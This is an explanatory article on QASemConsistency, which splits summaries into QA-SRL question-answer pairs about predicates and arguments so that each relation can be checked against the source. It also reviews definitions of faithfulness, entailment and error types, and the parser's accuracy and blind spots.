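# Finding Unsupported Content in a Summary with Question-Answer Pairs about Predicates and Arguments

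## What unsupported content is and why its location matters

Language models write summaries in their own words instead of copying sentences, and sometimes part of what they write has no basis in the original text. Researchers call such content hallucinated, unfaithful or unsupported. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found it in more than 70% of the one-sentence news summaries they tested. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, used different articles and much newer models, and their annotators judged about 15% of 2,044 summary sentences unfaithful. The rate was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5, then among the strongest models available, and 32% for the far smaller Qwen3-8B.

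At the lower of these rates, a faulty summary is probably mostly right, so it is useful to know which part is wrong. Localization means identifying that part, rather than deciding whether the summary has any fault. Cattan, Roit and colleagues propose a localization method called QASemConsistency in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, first posted in October 2024 and published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in January 2026. The method compares a summary with its source, the text that should support it, such as the article behind a news summary. It can also compare a biography with the Wikipedia page on its subject, or a search engine's answer with the pages it cites.

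Cattan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a news story from Wales. In the story, a 25-year-old man with measles has died at home in Swansea, the centre of an epidemic. An examination could not establish whether measles was the main cause of his death, and more tests will follow. An inquest will open and adjourn on the coming Tuesday. A language model summarized this in one sentence: an inquest into the death of a man who died of measles has opened and adjourned, after a post-mortem examination failed to show how he caught the illness.

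That sentence contains three mistakes. The man had measles, but nobody has established that he died of it. The examination failed to determine the cause of death, and how he caught the disease never came up. The inquest has also not opened yet. But the sentence is right that a man died, that he had measles, and that an examination took place and left a question unresolved.

### What counts as support

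Content is supported if a reader can infer it from the source with ordinary background knowledge. Computational linguists call this relation textual entailment and developed rules for judging it through a series of public contests in the 2000s. Under the rules in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007), a text entails a statement if a person with a common understanding of language and the world would infer from the text that the statement is most likely true. Very probable inferences therefore count as supported even if they are not logically certain. Judges could also assume common knowledge, such as the fact that a country's capital is in that country.

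Two examples from the contest show the difference between supported and unsupported statements. One passage describes the Shanghai Co-operation Organisation as an association binding Russia, China and four Central Asian republics, which supports the statement that China is a member. In another passage, a digital rights group has asked Italy's government to investigate Sony. This does not support the statement that the government is investigating Sony, because the group has only requested an investigation. The Welsh summary has the same fault, since it describes the inquest as having already happened when in the source it is still to come.

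Cattan and colleagues use an older definition of support, under which the source and background knowledge together must entail the statement, but background knowledge alone must not. For example, a report that boiling water spilled on Max's hand supports the statement that water hotter than 80 degrees Celsius spilled on his hand, since people know roughly how hot boiling water is. The report does not support the statement that water boils at 100 degrees, because a reader would know that without it. The study's annotators could look up what a term such as "six-under-par" means, but could not search the web to confirm something the source left out.

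The word "ordinary" is imprecise. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the source describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket and adds that he collected his sixth in 1986. The summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will see this as a paraphrase, but others will find no Masters victory in the source. Ding and colleagues created a separate category for sentences that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. It held about 9% of the sentences, compared with the 15% they found unfaithful outright. A method with only two labels has to assign each of these borderline cases to one or the other, however finely it divides the summary.

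### Contradicted, unmentioned and true

A source can fail to support a statement by contradicting it or by leaving it unconfirmed. In an example of contradiction from Ding and colleagues, the source has José Aldo making the eighth defence of his belt, against Conor McGregor, but the summary attributes the eighth defence to McGregor. The Welsh article, by contrast, doesn't rule out the death from measles, and the further tests might even confirm it. Cattan and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, label both cases unsupported.

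Merging the two cases makes sense because the label records whether the source gives grounds for a statement, and it doesn't in either case. Someone who cites the article for the claim that the man died of measles misreports the article, even if the tests later show that he did. Merging also matters in practice, because most of the unfaithful sentences that Ding and colleagues found (12 of the 15 percentage points) contained material that the source neither stated nor denied, and a check that looked only for contradictions would miss them. The merged label does lose some information, since a contradiction is usually the more serious fault. For this reason, the 2007 entailment contest tried a third label, "unknown", in an optional pilot.

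An unsupported statement can be true. Maynez and colleagues discuss an article about a London mayoral election that doesn't give the year. One model's summary correctly added "2016". They accept such additions when they are accurate and improve the summary, but in their data more than 90% of the additions from outside the source were wrong. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping factuality and hallucination entirely separate. Factuality depends on whether a statement agrees with the world, and hallucination on whether it agrees with what the model had to work from. Language models used as checkers have trouble with this distinction. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that these models tend to accept a statement that is absent from the source when it matches what the models learned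 in training.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic errors

Maynez and colleagues also sorted errors by where the material comes from. An extrinsic error adds something absent from the source, while an intrinsic error combines material from the source incorrectly. From the mayoral article, one model produced a politician called Nigel Goldsmith, which is an extrinsic error because no Nigel appears in the text. Another model wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and a mayor of London, but the mayor is Boris Johnson. Across the four systems they compared, 63% to 72% of summaries had an extrinsic error and 17% to 20% had an intrinsic one. The extrinsic figure is high partly because the models were trained on journalists' summaries, 73% of which contained outside material.

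A word that appears in a summary but not in the source is not necessarily an extrinsic error. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) includes a summary that mentions three fugitives. The number does not appear in the article, but it is correct and a reader can infer it. The same paper describes a program that replaces invented names with names from the source. If the program picks the wrong name, the sentence is still false, but the error is now intrinsic because the name comes from the source.

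This matters for localization because an intrinsic error is hard to detect from the summary's words alone. The Welsh summary consists almost entirely of things in the article, including a death, measles, an examination and an inquest, but it connects them incorrectly. A search for words that aren't in the article would find almost nothing.

Later papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), "intrinsic" means that the output contradicts the source, and "extrinsic" means that the output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. The death from measles is intrinsic in the original sense, because the summary builds it from the article's material, but extrinsic in the survey's sense. Bang and colleagues measure intrinsic errors against the input and extrinsic errors against the model's training data. *How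 Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions, under which every mismatch between a summary and its source is intrinsic. Cattan and colleagues stay close to the original meaning. If the Welsh summary had mentioned the death of a woman, they would class the woman as extrinsic, because the article mentions no woman.

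### Predicates, arguments and roles

Linguists use the terms "predicate" and "argument" to describe the connections that are wrong in intrinsic errors. In the sentence "Mary bought a book yesterday", the predicate is "bought", the word that expresses an event or state. Its arguments are "Mary", "a book" and "yesterday", and each fills a semantic role: Mary is the buyer, the book is the thing bought, and yesterday is the time. Semantic role labeling is the task of finding each predicate's arguments and their roles. Nouns can also be predicates. "Death" and "examination" are event nouns, which are derived from verbs and refer to events, and one can ask who died or who underwent the examination just as one can ask who bought the book.

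The sentence about Mary contains several small statements, and each can be wrong separately. If she bought the book last week, the time is wrong, but the buyer and the book are still right. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) bases its classification of summary errors on this structure. In its example, the source reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary changes "approved" to "rejected", the predicate is wrong. If it changes the Ebola vaccine to one for COVID-19, a main argument is wrong, and if it changes the year to 2014, a circumstance is wrong.

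Later work has kept this scheme. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, compared the existing classifications and found that most error types are intrinsic or extrinsic errors in a noun phrase or a predicate. *Where did you get that?* (2025) applies a slightly modified version of Pagnoni and colleagues' categories to summaries meant for analysts. Pagnoni and colleagues also list mistakes in the links between statements, such as a wrong order of events, which don't belong to any single predicate.

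In the Welsh summary, the predicate "died" has the right person but the wrong cause, and "establish" has the right subject, the examination, but the wrong object. In the texts that Cattan and colleagues annotated, 27% of predicates had some relations that the source supported and some that it did not.

### Who needs the location

A judge who assesses the Welsh sentence as a whole must call it unsupported, because the 2007 contest rules state that a statement fails if it includes any part that a reader cannot infer from the text. That verdict doesn't show which parts of the sentence are wrong, or that it contains three mistakes and several correct relations. The verdict stays the same if an editor changes "died of measles" to "had measles", and even if the editor then fixes what the examination failed to establish. It changes only once the editor also corrects the third mistake by placing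 the inquest in the future.

A reader told only that a summary contains unsupported content has to check the whole summary. Cattan and colleagues describe a summary of a mountain rescue in which the model correctly inferred that an injured paraglider had fallen, but placed the fall in the valley where the rescue team was training, 30 miles from the real site. If a warning marks the location of the fall as unsupported, the reader only has to check one line of the article.

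People and programs that correct summaries also need the location because the remedy depends on the error. They can replace a wrong site of the fall with the right one from the source, but they may have to delete an invented detail, which often has no counterpart there. FactEdit, the correction program in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), did best on wrong entities and predicates, while content invented outright was harder to correct. Among summaries with wrong entities or predicates, it raised the share that passed an automatic check by about 8 percentage points on one news collection and 13 on another.

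Yes-or-no labels limit what evaluators can learn when they compare models. Peisakhovsky and colleagues point out that such a label scores an output with many errors the same as an output with one, and does not help identify the kinds of mistakes a model tends to make. This problem grows with the length of the output. When Agnimo and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts hallucination, they gave a response in their source-based test a quality of zero if annotators had marked even one unsupported span in it, and those responses averaged 194 tokens (words or pieces of words). A graded rating does not solve this by itself. Pagnoni and colleagues tried rating full summaries on a scale in a pilot study but abandoned it because the ratings did not show where errors were and the annotators agreed less.

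QASemConsistency first uses a parser model to write short question-answer pairs about each verb and event noun in the summary, such as "Who died? A man". Each pair represents one relation between a predicate and an argument. A person, or an entailment model that judges whether one text follows from another, then labels each pair as supported or unsupported by the source. The unsupported pairs show where the errors are, and the percentage of supported pairs is the summary's overall score.

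## How a predicate becomes questions and answers

QASemConsistency takes its question format, QA-SRL, from *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* by He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer (2015). An annotator receives a sentence with one verb marked and writes the questions about that verb that the sentence answers. Every question contains the verb, and every answer is a phrase from the sentence. For "UCD finished the 2006 championship as Dublin champions", an annotator wrote "Who finished something? UCD", "What did someone finish? The 2006 championship" and "What did someone finish something as? Dublin champions". The questions replace role labels, so "Who finished something?" identifies UCD's role without calling it an agent.

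### The seven slots

Annotators write each question by filling in a template of seven slots in a fixed order, choosing from a short menu for each slot. Only the question word and the verb are required. The subject and object slots can hold only "someone" or "something", which stand in for arguments that the pair does not name. The table shows the template filled in for one question about Mary's book and two about the Welsh summary.

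| Question word | Auxiliary | Subject | Verb | Object | Preposition | Miscellaneous | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | did | someone | buy | something | | | yesterday |
| What | has | | been opened | | | | an inquest into the death of a man |
| What | did | something | fail | | to | do | to establish how he got the illness |

The menus allow more than a million combinations, most of them ungrammatical. FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues therefore gave annotators an autocomplete menu that blocks strings such as "What did been appeared?" (*Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing*, 2018).

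The template helps locate unsupported content because it keeps other facts out of the question. Someone writing freely might ask "Who died of measles?" and answer "a man". The source supports the claim that a man died, but the question contains the wrong cause, so the whole pair fails. The template gives "Who died?" and puts the cause in a separate pair.

Klein, Mamou and colleagues (2020) note in *QANom*, an extension of the format to nouns, that the slots for the question word, preposition and placeholders carry the core meaning, while the auxiliary and the verb form only make the question grammatical. "What has someone proven?" and "What has been proven by someone?" ask about the same role. But the auxiliary can be decisive when checking a summary. The Welsh inquest has not opened yet, so the word "has" makes "What has been opened?" wrong. Auxiliaries also record negation ("didn't") and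 uncertainty. In an example from *On the Limits of Learning to Actively Learn Semantic Representations* (Koshorek, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019), Elizabeth Warren decided to run for president, and the matching question is "Who might run?" because the run is still in the future.

A question can have several answers if the sentence mentions the same thing more than once. In the Welsh summary, "Who got something?" has two answers, "he" and "a man". The answers are words from the summary, so a reader can trace an unsupported pair to a particular phrase.

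Copying whole phrases also has a disadvantage, since a phrase can contain a predicate of its own. One pair in the Welsh example is "Who was examined? A man who died of measles". Cattan and colleagues mark it as supported, although the source doesn't establish that he died of measles. The label makes sense only if the phrase is used just to identify the man, and the cause of death is judged separately in the pair about "died".

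### Events and their participants

The idea of splitting a sentence into single relations comes from Neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of sentence meaning that grew out of a 1967 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson wanted to explain why "Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen" entails "Jones buttered the toast". *Event semantics* (Maienborn, 2011) explains that logicians had until then treated "buttered" as a relation between Jones and the toast. Adding the kitchen turns this into a different relation, among three things, and no rule of logic leads from that relation back to the one between two.

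Davidson's solution was to say that the sentence describes an event, written *e* below. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and":

∃e [Butter(e, Jones, Toast) ∧ In(e, Kitchen)]

In words, there is an event in which Jones butters the toast, and that event is in the kitchen. "A and B" implies A, so if the whole statement is true, it remains true without the part about the kitchen.

Davidson still kept Jones and the toast together inside the verb. Wellwood (2026), in *Events and Argument Structure*, traces the next step to Hector-Neri Castañeda, who proposed in 1967 to give each participant a statement of its own, and to Terence Parsons, who developed the proposal in 1990. This is the "Neo" version:

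∃e [Butter(e) ∧ Agent(e, Jones) ∧ Patient(e, Toast) ∧ In(e, Kitchen)]

The verb now specifies only the kind of event. The agent, the patient (the thing acted on) and the place each have a separate conjunct (one of the statements joined by "and"). Dropping one conjunct removes the kitchen, and dropping more of them leaves "Jones did something" or "Something happened to the toast".

Cattan and colleagues apply this analysis to an example that describes two events, "Mary bought a book yesterday and gave it to John with a smile":

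∃e₁, e₂ [Buying(e₁) ∧ Agent(e₁, Mary) ∧ Theme(e₁, Book) ∧ Time(e₁, Yesterday) ∧ Giving(e₂) ∧ Agent(e₂, Mary) ∧ Recipient(e₂, John) ∧ Theme(e₂, Book) ∧ Manner(e₂, Smile)]

"Theme" here means the thing bought or given. The pairs correspond to the conjuncts as follows (the wording of the recipient question is slightly edited).

| Conjunct | Pair |
|---|---|
| Agent(e₁, Mary) | Who bought something? Mary |
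| Theme(e₁, Book) | What did someone buy? A book |
| Time(e₁, Yesterday) | When did someone buy something? Yesterday |
| Agent(e₂, Mary) | Who gave something? Mary |
| Recipient(e₂, John) | Who did someone give something to? John |
| Theme(e₂, Book) | What did someone give? A book |
| Manner(e₂, Smile) | How did someone give? With a smile |

The table has seven pairs for the formula's nine conjuncts. Buying(e₁) and Giving(e₂) have no pairs of their own because every question about an event already includes its verb. If Mary bought nothing, the error shows up in the pairs about buying.

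Another difference is that the pairs preserve tense and the formula does not. A pair needs to keep both the tense and the aspect of the summary. In an example from Wellwood, "Ann was drawing a circle" does not entail that she drew one, because she may have stopped halfway. Changing "was drawing" to "drew" in a pair would therefore add a claim that isn't in the summary.

### What a pair asserts

A question asserts nothing by itself, so a judge needs a way to read a question and its answer as a statement. Cattan and colleagues advised their annotators to rephrase each pair as one: "What did someone open? An investigation" becomes "Someone opened an investigation". Here "someone" means "there is someone who", and "something" means "there is something that". Under this reading, "Who bought something? Mary" asserts:

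∃e ∃x [Buying(e) ∧ Agent(e, Mary) ∧ Theme(e, x)]

The question-answer pair means only that Mary bought something, so it remains true if she bought a newspaper in the source rather than a book.

An example from the instructions that Cattan and colleagues wrote for language models acting as judges shows why "someone" in a question should be able to mean anyone. In it, an article reports that Real Madrid beat PSG in the Champions League final. The pair "Who won something? PSG" is unsupported, because PSG didn't win anything. The pair "What did someone win? The UEFA Champions League" is supported, because Real Madrid won it. Suppose a summary says that PSG won the Champions League. The first pair fails and the second passes, so a reader can tell that the summary names the wrong winner. If "someone" had to mean PSG, both pairs would fail, and the reader couldn't tell whether the summary had the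 wrong club or the wrong trophy.

An ordinary positive statement entails each of its correctly written question-answer pairs, because each pair only drops conjuncts from the statement's meaning. If the source does not support one of the pairs, the sentence therefore goes beyond the source. A source can still support every pair without supporting the whole sentence, since the pairs may be true of different events. A negated sentence may not entail its pairs. For example, "Mary didn't buy a book yesterday" does not entail that she didn't buy a book.

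### Event nouns and "is a" statements

Event nouns can take the same questions as verbs. Wellwood cites supporting evidence from Parsons, who observed that "The Romans destroyed the city quickly" and "The destruction of the city by the Romans was quick" entail each other.

QANom applies this idea to event nouns by using the related verb in the questions. For "proofs" in a sentence saying that Thomas has provided proofs for the existence of God, the pairs are "Who has proved something? Thomas" and "What has someone proved? The existence of God". For "examination" in the Welsh summary, the questions use "examined". The answer to "Why was someone examined?" is "to establish how he got the illness", which the source doesn't support. Since "died" and "death" lead to the same questions, Cattan and colleagues can list the pairs for both words together.

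Finding the nouns takes two steps. A program first collects every noun with a related verb, using two lexical databases and a list of forms made by adding common endings to verbs. If a noun has several related verbs, the program picks the one whose spelling is closest to the noun.

The second step is to decide whether the noun refers to an event in the sentence. *QASem Parsing* (Klein, Hirsch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts "the construction of the offices" with "near the huge construction". The first is an event, and it is natural to ask what someone constructed. The second is a building, so it gets no questions. The QANom annotators applied this test by checking whether questions using the verb sounded natural. They would accept "organization" in "the organization of conferences and seminars" and reject it in "health care organization".

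Annotators applying the test accepted 14,243 of the 32,182 candidate nouns in the QANom dataset, or 44%. Two annotators working separately made the same decision about 82% of the time, so some cases are unclear even to people. Event nouns are also harder to ask questions about than verbs because their arguments are often further away in the sentence. Klein and colleagues found that 43% of the arguments in QANom had no close grammatical link to the noun, compared with 29% for verbs in QA-SRL.

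Neither dataset covers the verb "is" in sentences such as "John is a musician", so Cattan and colleagues prompt a general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write pairs such as "Who is a musician? John". These make up 15% of the pairs in biographies. The parser's accuracy figures come from the verb and noun datasets, so they don't apply to these pairs.

### Why questions instead of role labels

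Linguists used role labels long before QA-SRL. The two best-known collections are PropBank, which numbers the roles of each verb, and FrameNet, which gives them descriptive names. Koshorek and colleagues compare PropBank with QA-SRL on the sentence "Elizabeth Warren announced her candidacy at a rally in Massachusetts". PropBank labels Warren ARG0, the candidacy ARG1 and the rally ARGM-LOC. The QA-SRL questions are "Who announced something?", "What did someone announce?" and "Where did someone announce something?"

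Anyone who reads English can understand the questions, but the meanings of the numbered labels depend on the verb and have to be looked up in the PropBank lexicon. QA-SRL's annotation manual is therefore shorter, at 5 pages compared with 89 for PropBank and 119 for FrameNet. He and colleagues hired ten freelancers without linguistic training and gave them a short tutorial, and the freelancers annotated more than 3,000 sentences within weeks. The largest fully annotated FrameNet collection was about the same size after decades of work.

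On news sentences that experts had already labeled with PropBank relations, the freelancers' question-answer pairs covered 86% of those relations. Coverage was 90% for the core roles, such as who acted and what was affected, but only 64% for circumstances such as time and manner.

Some pairs had no PropBank counterpart because they recorded something a reader infers. One sentence says that it was a clarinettist's mother's birthday, so he was going to play her favourite tune. An annotator wrote "When would someone play something? His mother's birthday", although the birthday is not grammatically attached to "play". *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (Roit, Klein and colleagues, 2019) checked 100 of its annotators' answers that were missing from PropBank and found only 32 wrong or incomplete. Such additions help fact-checking, because a summary can be wrong in what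 it implies as well as in what it states.

Plain questions are less exact than role labels. *QASem Parsing* acknowledges that a fixed set of labels may suit tasks that depend on fine, well-defined distinctions. The same role can also have several correct questions, so a program cannot easily tell whether two differently worded pairs mean the same thing. This is a smaller problem for QASemConsistency because it generates pairs only for the summary and compares each one with the source text. Plain questions also let crowd workers judge the pairs after some training in the task, without learning a system of labels.

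### QA-SRL Bank 2.0

A parser needs far more examples than ten freelancers produced. FitzGerald and colleagues collected them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One worker wrote questions about a marked verb and highlighted the answers. Two others then independently answered each question or rejected it as invalid. Workers earned more for each additional question about the same verb, which encouraged them to be thorough.

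The result, QA-SRL Bank 2.0, contains 265,140 valid pairs for 64,018 sentences from Wikipedia, the news site Wikinews and science textbooks. It took 1,165 workers nine days and cost $43,647, or about 33 cents per verb, compared with about 50 cents for the 2015 dataset. Both checkers accepted 89% of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues also had workers primed to be more critical recheck part of the collection, and 86% of the judgments on previously accepted questions were favourable.

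The larger collection is less complete than the smaller one. FitzGerald and colleagues pooled the pairs that different annotators had written for 100 verbs, removed the bad ones, and measured what share of the remaining pairs each method had found. The new method found 72.4%, while the 2015 method, which used trained freelancers, found 86.6%. Precision, the share of pairs that were correct, was similar, at 95.7% and 97.5%.

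Much of the difference comes from overly strict checking. When the rejected questions were put back, the new method found 85.4% of the pairs, and precision fell by less than a point. Roit and colleagues identify a deeper problem in both datasets. Only one person wrote the questions for each verb, and checkers could only remove bad questions, not add missing ones. Roit and colleagues had two trained workers write questions independently and a third merge their questions. This produced 25% more roles per verb at a similar cost.

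Gaps in the examples matter because a parser trained on them can learn to leave out the same kinds of relations, and a relation without a question doesn't get checked against the source. Cattan and colleagues trained their parser on the large 2018 collection and QANom, and tested it on verbs using the more complete set from Roit and colleagues.

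## The parser and its errors

Every later step depends on the question-answer pairs the parser produces. A relation the parser leaves out goes unchecked, and a pair that the summary doesn't imply may fail the check even though the summary is correct.

### From a sentence to a set of pairs

Klein and colleagues described the procedure in *QASem Parsing*, and Cattan and colleagues kept its architecture. A standard tagger first labels each word's part of speech. In "Both were shot in the confrontation with police", it labels "shot" as a verb, which makes it a predicate. Candidate nouns such as "confrontation" must also pass a classifier that detects event nouns. The released 2022 tool accepts a noun if the classifier's score is above 0.7, and users can change that threshold.

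A sentence with no verb and no event noun produces no pairs. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) use pairs in *QAPyramid* to measure how much of a human-written summary a model's summary covers. One of their news summaries included the line "Lewis Hamilton over half-a-second clear of team-mate Nico Rosberg". Their software found no predicate in that line, so they wrote the pairs by hand.

The model that writes the pairs handles one predicate at a time. Its input is the whole sentence with a marker on each side of the predicate, followed by the predicate's verb form ("confront" for "confrontation"), which the model needs for its questions. It writes all the pairs for that predicate as one string, with one separator between pairs, another between a question and its answers, and a third between answers to the same question. A short program then splits the string at the separators. For "confrontation",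 the result is "Who confronted with something? Both" and "What did someone confront with? Police".

The model learned the seven-slot template from examples and isn't forced to follow it, but Klein and colleagues found that only 1.2% of its question-answer pairs broke the format. In nearly all of those, the answer didn't match the words of the sentence, usually because of how the model splits words into pieces.

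### Answers first or questions first

The 2018 parser by FitzGerald and colleagues finds the answers first and then writes a question for each. It considers every unbroken stretch of words in the sentence (210 in a 20-word sentence). A model estimates the probability that each stretch answers some question about the verb, and the parser keeps the stretches whose probability is above a chosen threshold. Another model then fills in the seven question slots for each answer, one at a time. The parser groups answers that receive the same question.

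The threshold lets users decide whether they would rather miss answers or accept wrong ones. FitzGerald and colleagues lowered it to 0.2 to fill gaps in their own data, which gave them 92,080 additional questions about sentences they had already annotated. Three people checked each question, and half of the questions passed all three checks.

For a final test, they set the threshold so that the parser generated about two questions per verb, as their annotators had. Judges found 82.6% of the questions and 77.6% of the answers correct. One mistake came from a sentence containing "the perpetrators never appeared to look at the camera". The parser generated "When did someone appear? Never", but the question should have been "When did someone appear to do something?"

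The 2022 parser writes each question before its answer. Klein and colleagues built it on T5, a language model that turns one text into another and was already trained on a large body of English writing. They trained it further on verbs and event nouns together. The training data covered 95,253 verbs but only 9,226 event nouns, so they repeated the noun examples 14 times to balance the two.

Writing the question first makes a new kind of error possible. If the sentence doesn't answer the question, the model still has to produce an answer. For example, from "Prosecutors claim political assassinations and suicide attacks were planned", the model produced "Who assassinated someone? Prosecutors".

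Klein and colleagues used a small version of T5 to limit the computing required. Cattan and colleagues replaced it with a version with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### Scoring answers and questions

Researchers score a parser by comparing its pairs with pairs that people wrote for the same predicate. Two answers often differ by a few words, so the comparison uses their overlap, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in the two combined:

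overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Klein et al. and Cattan et al. both count two answers as a match if their overlap is at least 0.3. Each answer can match only one answer in the other set.

For example, annotators took two answers, "Daniel Ammann" and "its new president", from the sentence "The company also announced Daniel Ammann as its new president". The 2022 parser gave a single answer, "Daniel Ammann as its new president". It shares three of its six words with "its new president", an overlap of 0.5, and two with "Daniel Ammann", an overlap of 0.33. Either would count as a match, but the parser's answer can match only one of them, so the other counts as missed.

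Precision (P) is the share of the parser's answers that have a match, and recall (R) is the share of the annotators' answers that have one. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low.

An unlabeled score compares only the answers. A labeled score also requires the questions to be about the same role, which a program decides by reducing each question to a simplified grammatical role. The difference matters for checking a summary because a pair with the right answer can still reverse what happened. The sentence about the confrontation supports the pair "Who shot someone? Police". If a parser wrote "Who was shot? Police" instead, the pair would count as correct under the unlabeled score because the answer is the same.

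The table gives F1 scores on the same test collections. The event-noun figures in the top row come from a version of the 2018 parser retrained on nouns.

| Parser | Verbs, unlabeled | Verbs, labeled | Event nouns, unlabeled | Event nouns, labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 pipeline | 68.3 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
| 2022 QASem | 68.6 | 57.6 | 59.2 | 44.7 |
| QASemConsistency | 75.9 | not reported | 72.4 | not reported |

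For verbs, the 2022 parser was hardly better than the 2018 one at finding answers but much better at generating the right questions for them. Even so, about one in six of its matched answers for verbs, and about one in four for event nouns, came with a question that the program classified as being about a different role.

Cattan and colleagues report only unlabeled scores for their larger parser. Its gains of 7.3 points for verbs and 13.2 for event nouns are therefore in identifying answer spans, and we don't know how often it generates the right question. Some wording errors are harmless, such as the pair "How someone died? From measles" for the Welsh summary, which is ungrammatical but easy to understand.

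A parser trained on one kind of text also works fairly well on another. Klein and colleagues trained separate models on Wikipedia, news and science textbooks, then tested them on Wikipedia and news. Models trained on a different kind of text from the test scored 0.7 to 3 points lower in unlabeled F1 than the model trained on the same kind. This is encouraging for parsing summaries, although the test didn't include sentences written by language models.

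### The 2022 audit

Automatic scores understate how well parsers perform, because people can often divide a sentence into question-answer pairs in several acceptable ways. To measure this effect, Klein and colleagues checked 200 apparent errors of the 2022 parser by hand, 100 for verbs and 100 for event nouns. Each set of 100 contained 50 parser pairs that matched none of the annotators' pairs and 50 annotators' pairs that the parser seemed to have missed.

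They accepted 21 of the 50 unmatched verb pairs and 18 of the 50 unmatched noun pairs. The parser's output contained a correct counterpart for 20 of the verb pairs and 8 of the noun pairs that it seemed to have missed.

Klein and colleagues used these shares to correct the scores. For event nouns, 64.3% of the parser's answers had a match. Adding 36% of the remaining 35.7% raises precision to 77.2%, and the same method raises recall from 54.8% to 62.0%. For verbs, they estimated precision at 87.0% and recall at 78.6%. Applying the method to the verb scores they published for this model gives 86.2% and 77.4%, a difference too small to matter here. With samples of only 50, each corrected figure could be off by three to five points.

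Some of the pairs that Klein and colleagues accepted would still cause trouble in a fact check. The pair that joins Daniel Ammann to his new post is a fair reading of the sentence, but if the source gave him a different post, the whole pair would fail without showing which part was wrong. They also accepted "Where did someone minister something? Scotland", which the parser derived from a mention of a Scottish cabinet minister. It is hard to see how a judge could compare that with an article. For fact checking, the parser's precision on event nouns is probably lower than the reported 77.2%.

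### False alarms

Cattan and colleagues found similar errors in the output of their larger parser. One summary reports that a man "has been arrested on suspicion of murder" after another man "was found dead at a house in Cambridgeshire". The parser produced "Where was someone arrested? At a house in Cambridgeshire", which attaches the place to the wrong verb. Unless the article places the arrest at the house, a careful judge will mark this pair unsupported, and the parser's error will look like an error in the summary.

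The parser makes stranger errors with event nouns. For a summary about a Swede kidnapped by Islamist militants in Mali, it generated "Where did someone militantise?" from "militants" and "Who was captained?" from "captivity". "Militants" does not name an event, so the classifier should have rejected it before the parser generated any questions. For "captivity", either the program that looks up related verbs supplied the wrong verb or the parser garbled the right one.

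PyPI's *QA based Semantics*, the download page for the released parser, has another example in its sample output. The sentence is about plans for Afghanistan's new president to attend a summit, and one of the pairs is "What planned something? Plans". The answer to "What did something plan?" runs to the end of the sentence and includes the separate statement that an audit of votes has made the visit impossible. An error in that statement would make the pair about the plan fail too.

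A reader who sees a nonsensical question like "Who was captained?" will probably ignore it. The arrest pair is more troublesome because it sounds natural, and only someone who rereads the summary will notice that it doesn't give a place for the arrest. If an invented pair happens to be true, it counts as supported and slightly raises the summary's score, even though the summary doesn't contain that claim.

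### Relations that nobody checks

A missed pair is harder to notice than an invented one because it doesn't appear in the output. The 2022 audit gives an idea of how often this happens. Suppose a summary contains 15 relations, ten with verbs and five with event nouns. The table shows what the parser would produce on average at the audited precision and recall.

| | Relations in the summary | Found | Missed | Faulty pairs added |
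|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 10 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Event nouns | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 15 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The judge never checks about 4 of the 15 relations. If exactly one relation in the summary is wrong, and the parser is equally likely to miss any relation of the same type, there is roughly a one in four chance that the judge never checks the error. The faulty pairs can also make the score too low. If the source supports all 15 relations but both faulty pairs fail, the summary scores about 84% instead of 100%.

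Klein and colleagues found that the parser was more likely to leave out questions beginning with "why" or "how", which depend more on common sense. It also missed circumstances in unusual positions. One sentence describes a bus whose top deck was crushed "after hitting the truck and spinning", and the parser produced no question about when the bus spun. With event nouns, it often missed arguments that the sentence only implies. A reader of "As a protest against the punishment, Issawi began a publicized hunger strike" understands that the hunger strike was the protest, but the parser produced no question-answer pair for this.

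These gaps are a problem for a fact check because summaries can easily get causes and reasons wrong. In the Welsh summary, only one pair, with a question about how someone died, shows the false cause of death as an unsupported relation. Without that pair, the check would not detect the summary's most serious mistake.

The later parser should miss fewer relations, since its F1 scores are higher. Cattan and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately or give a new audit, so it is unclear how many fewer. The estimate in the table may also be too optimistic, because the parser works only on predicates that earlier steps have marked. Any verb or event noun that those steps overlook adds to the unchecked content.

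### Filtering and confidence

Cattan and colleagues had a person remove faulty pairs before the annotation began. This person checked that each pair made sense and correctly expressed a relation in the summary. Going through 500 pairs took less than an hour, or about seven seconds a pair. At that speed, filtering is practical for a research collection of about 3,000 pairs, but not for a program that has to check summaries as people request them. Filtering also can't recover relations that the parser missed, because the person sees only the pairs it produced.

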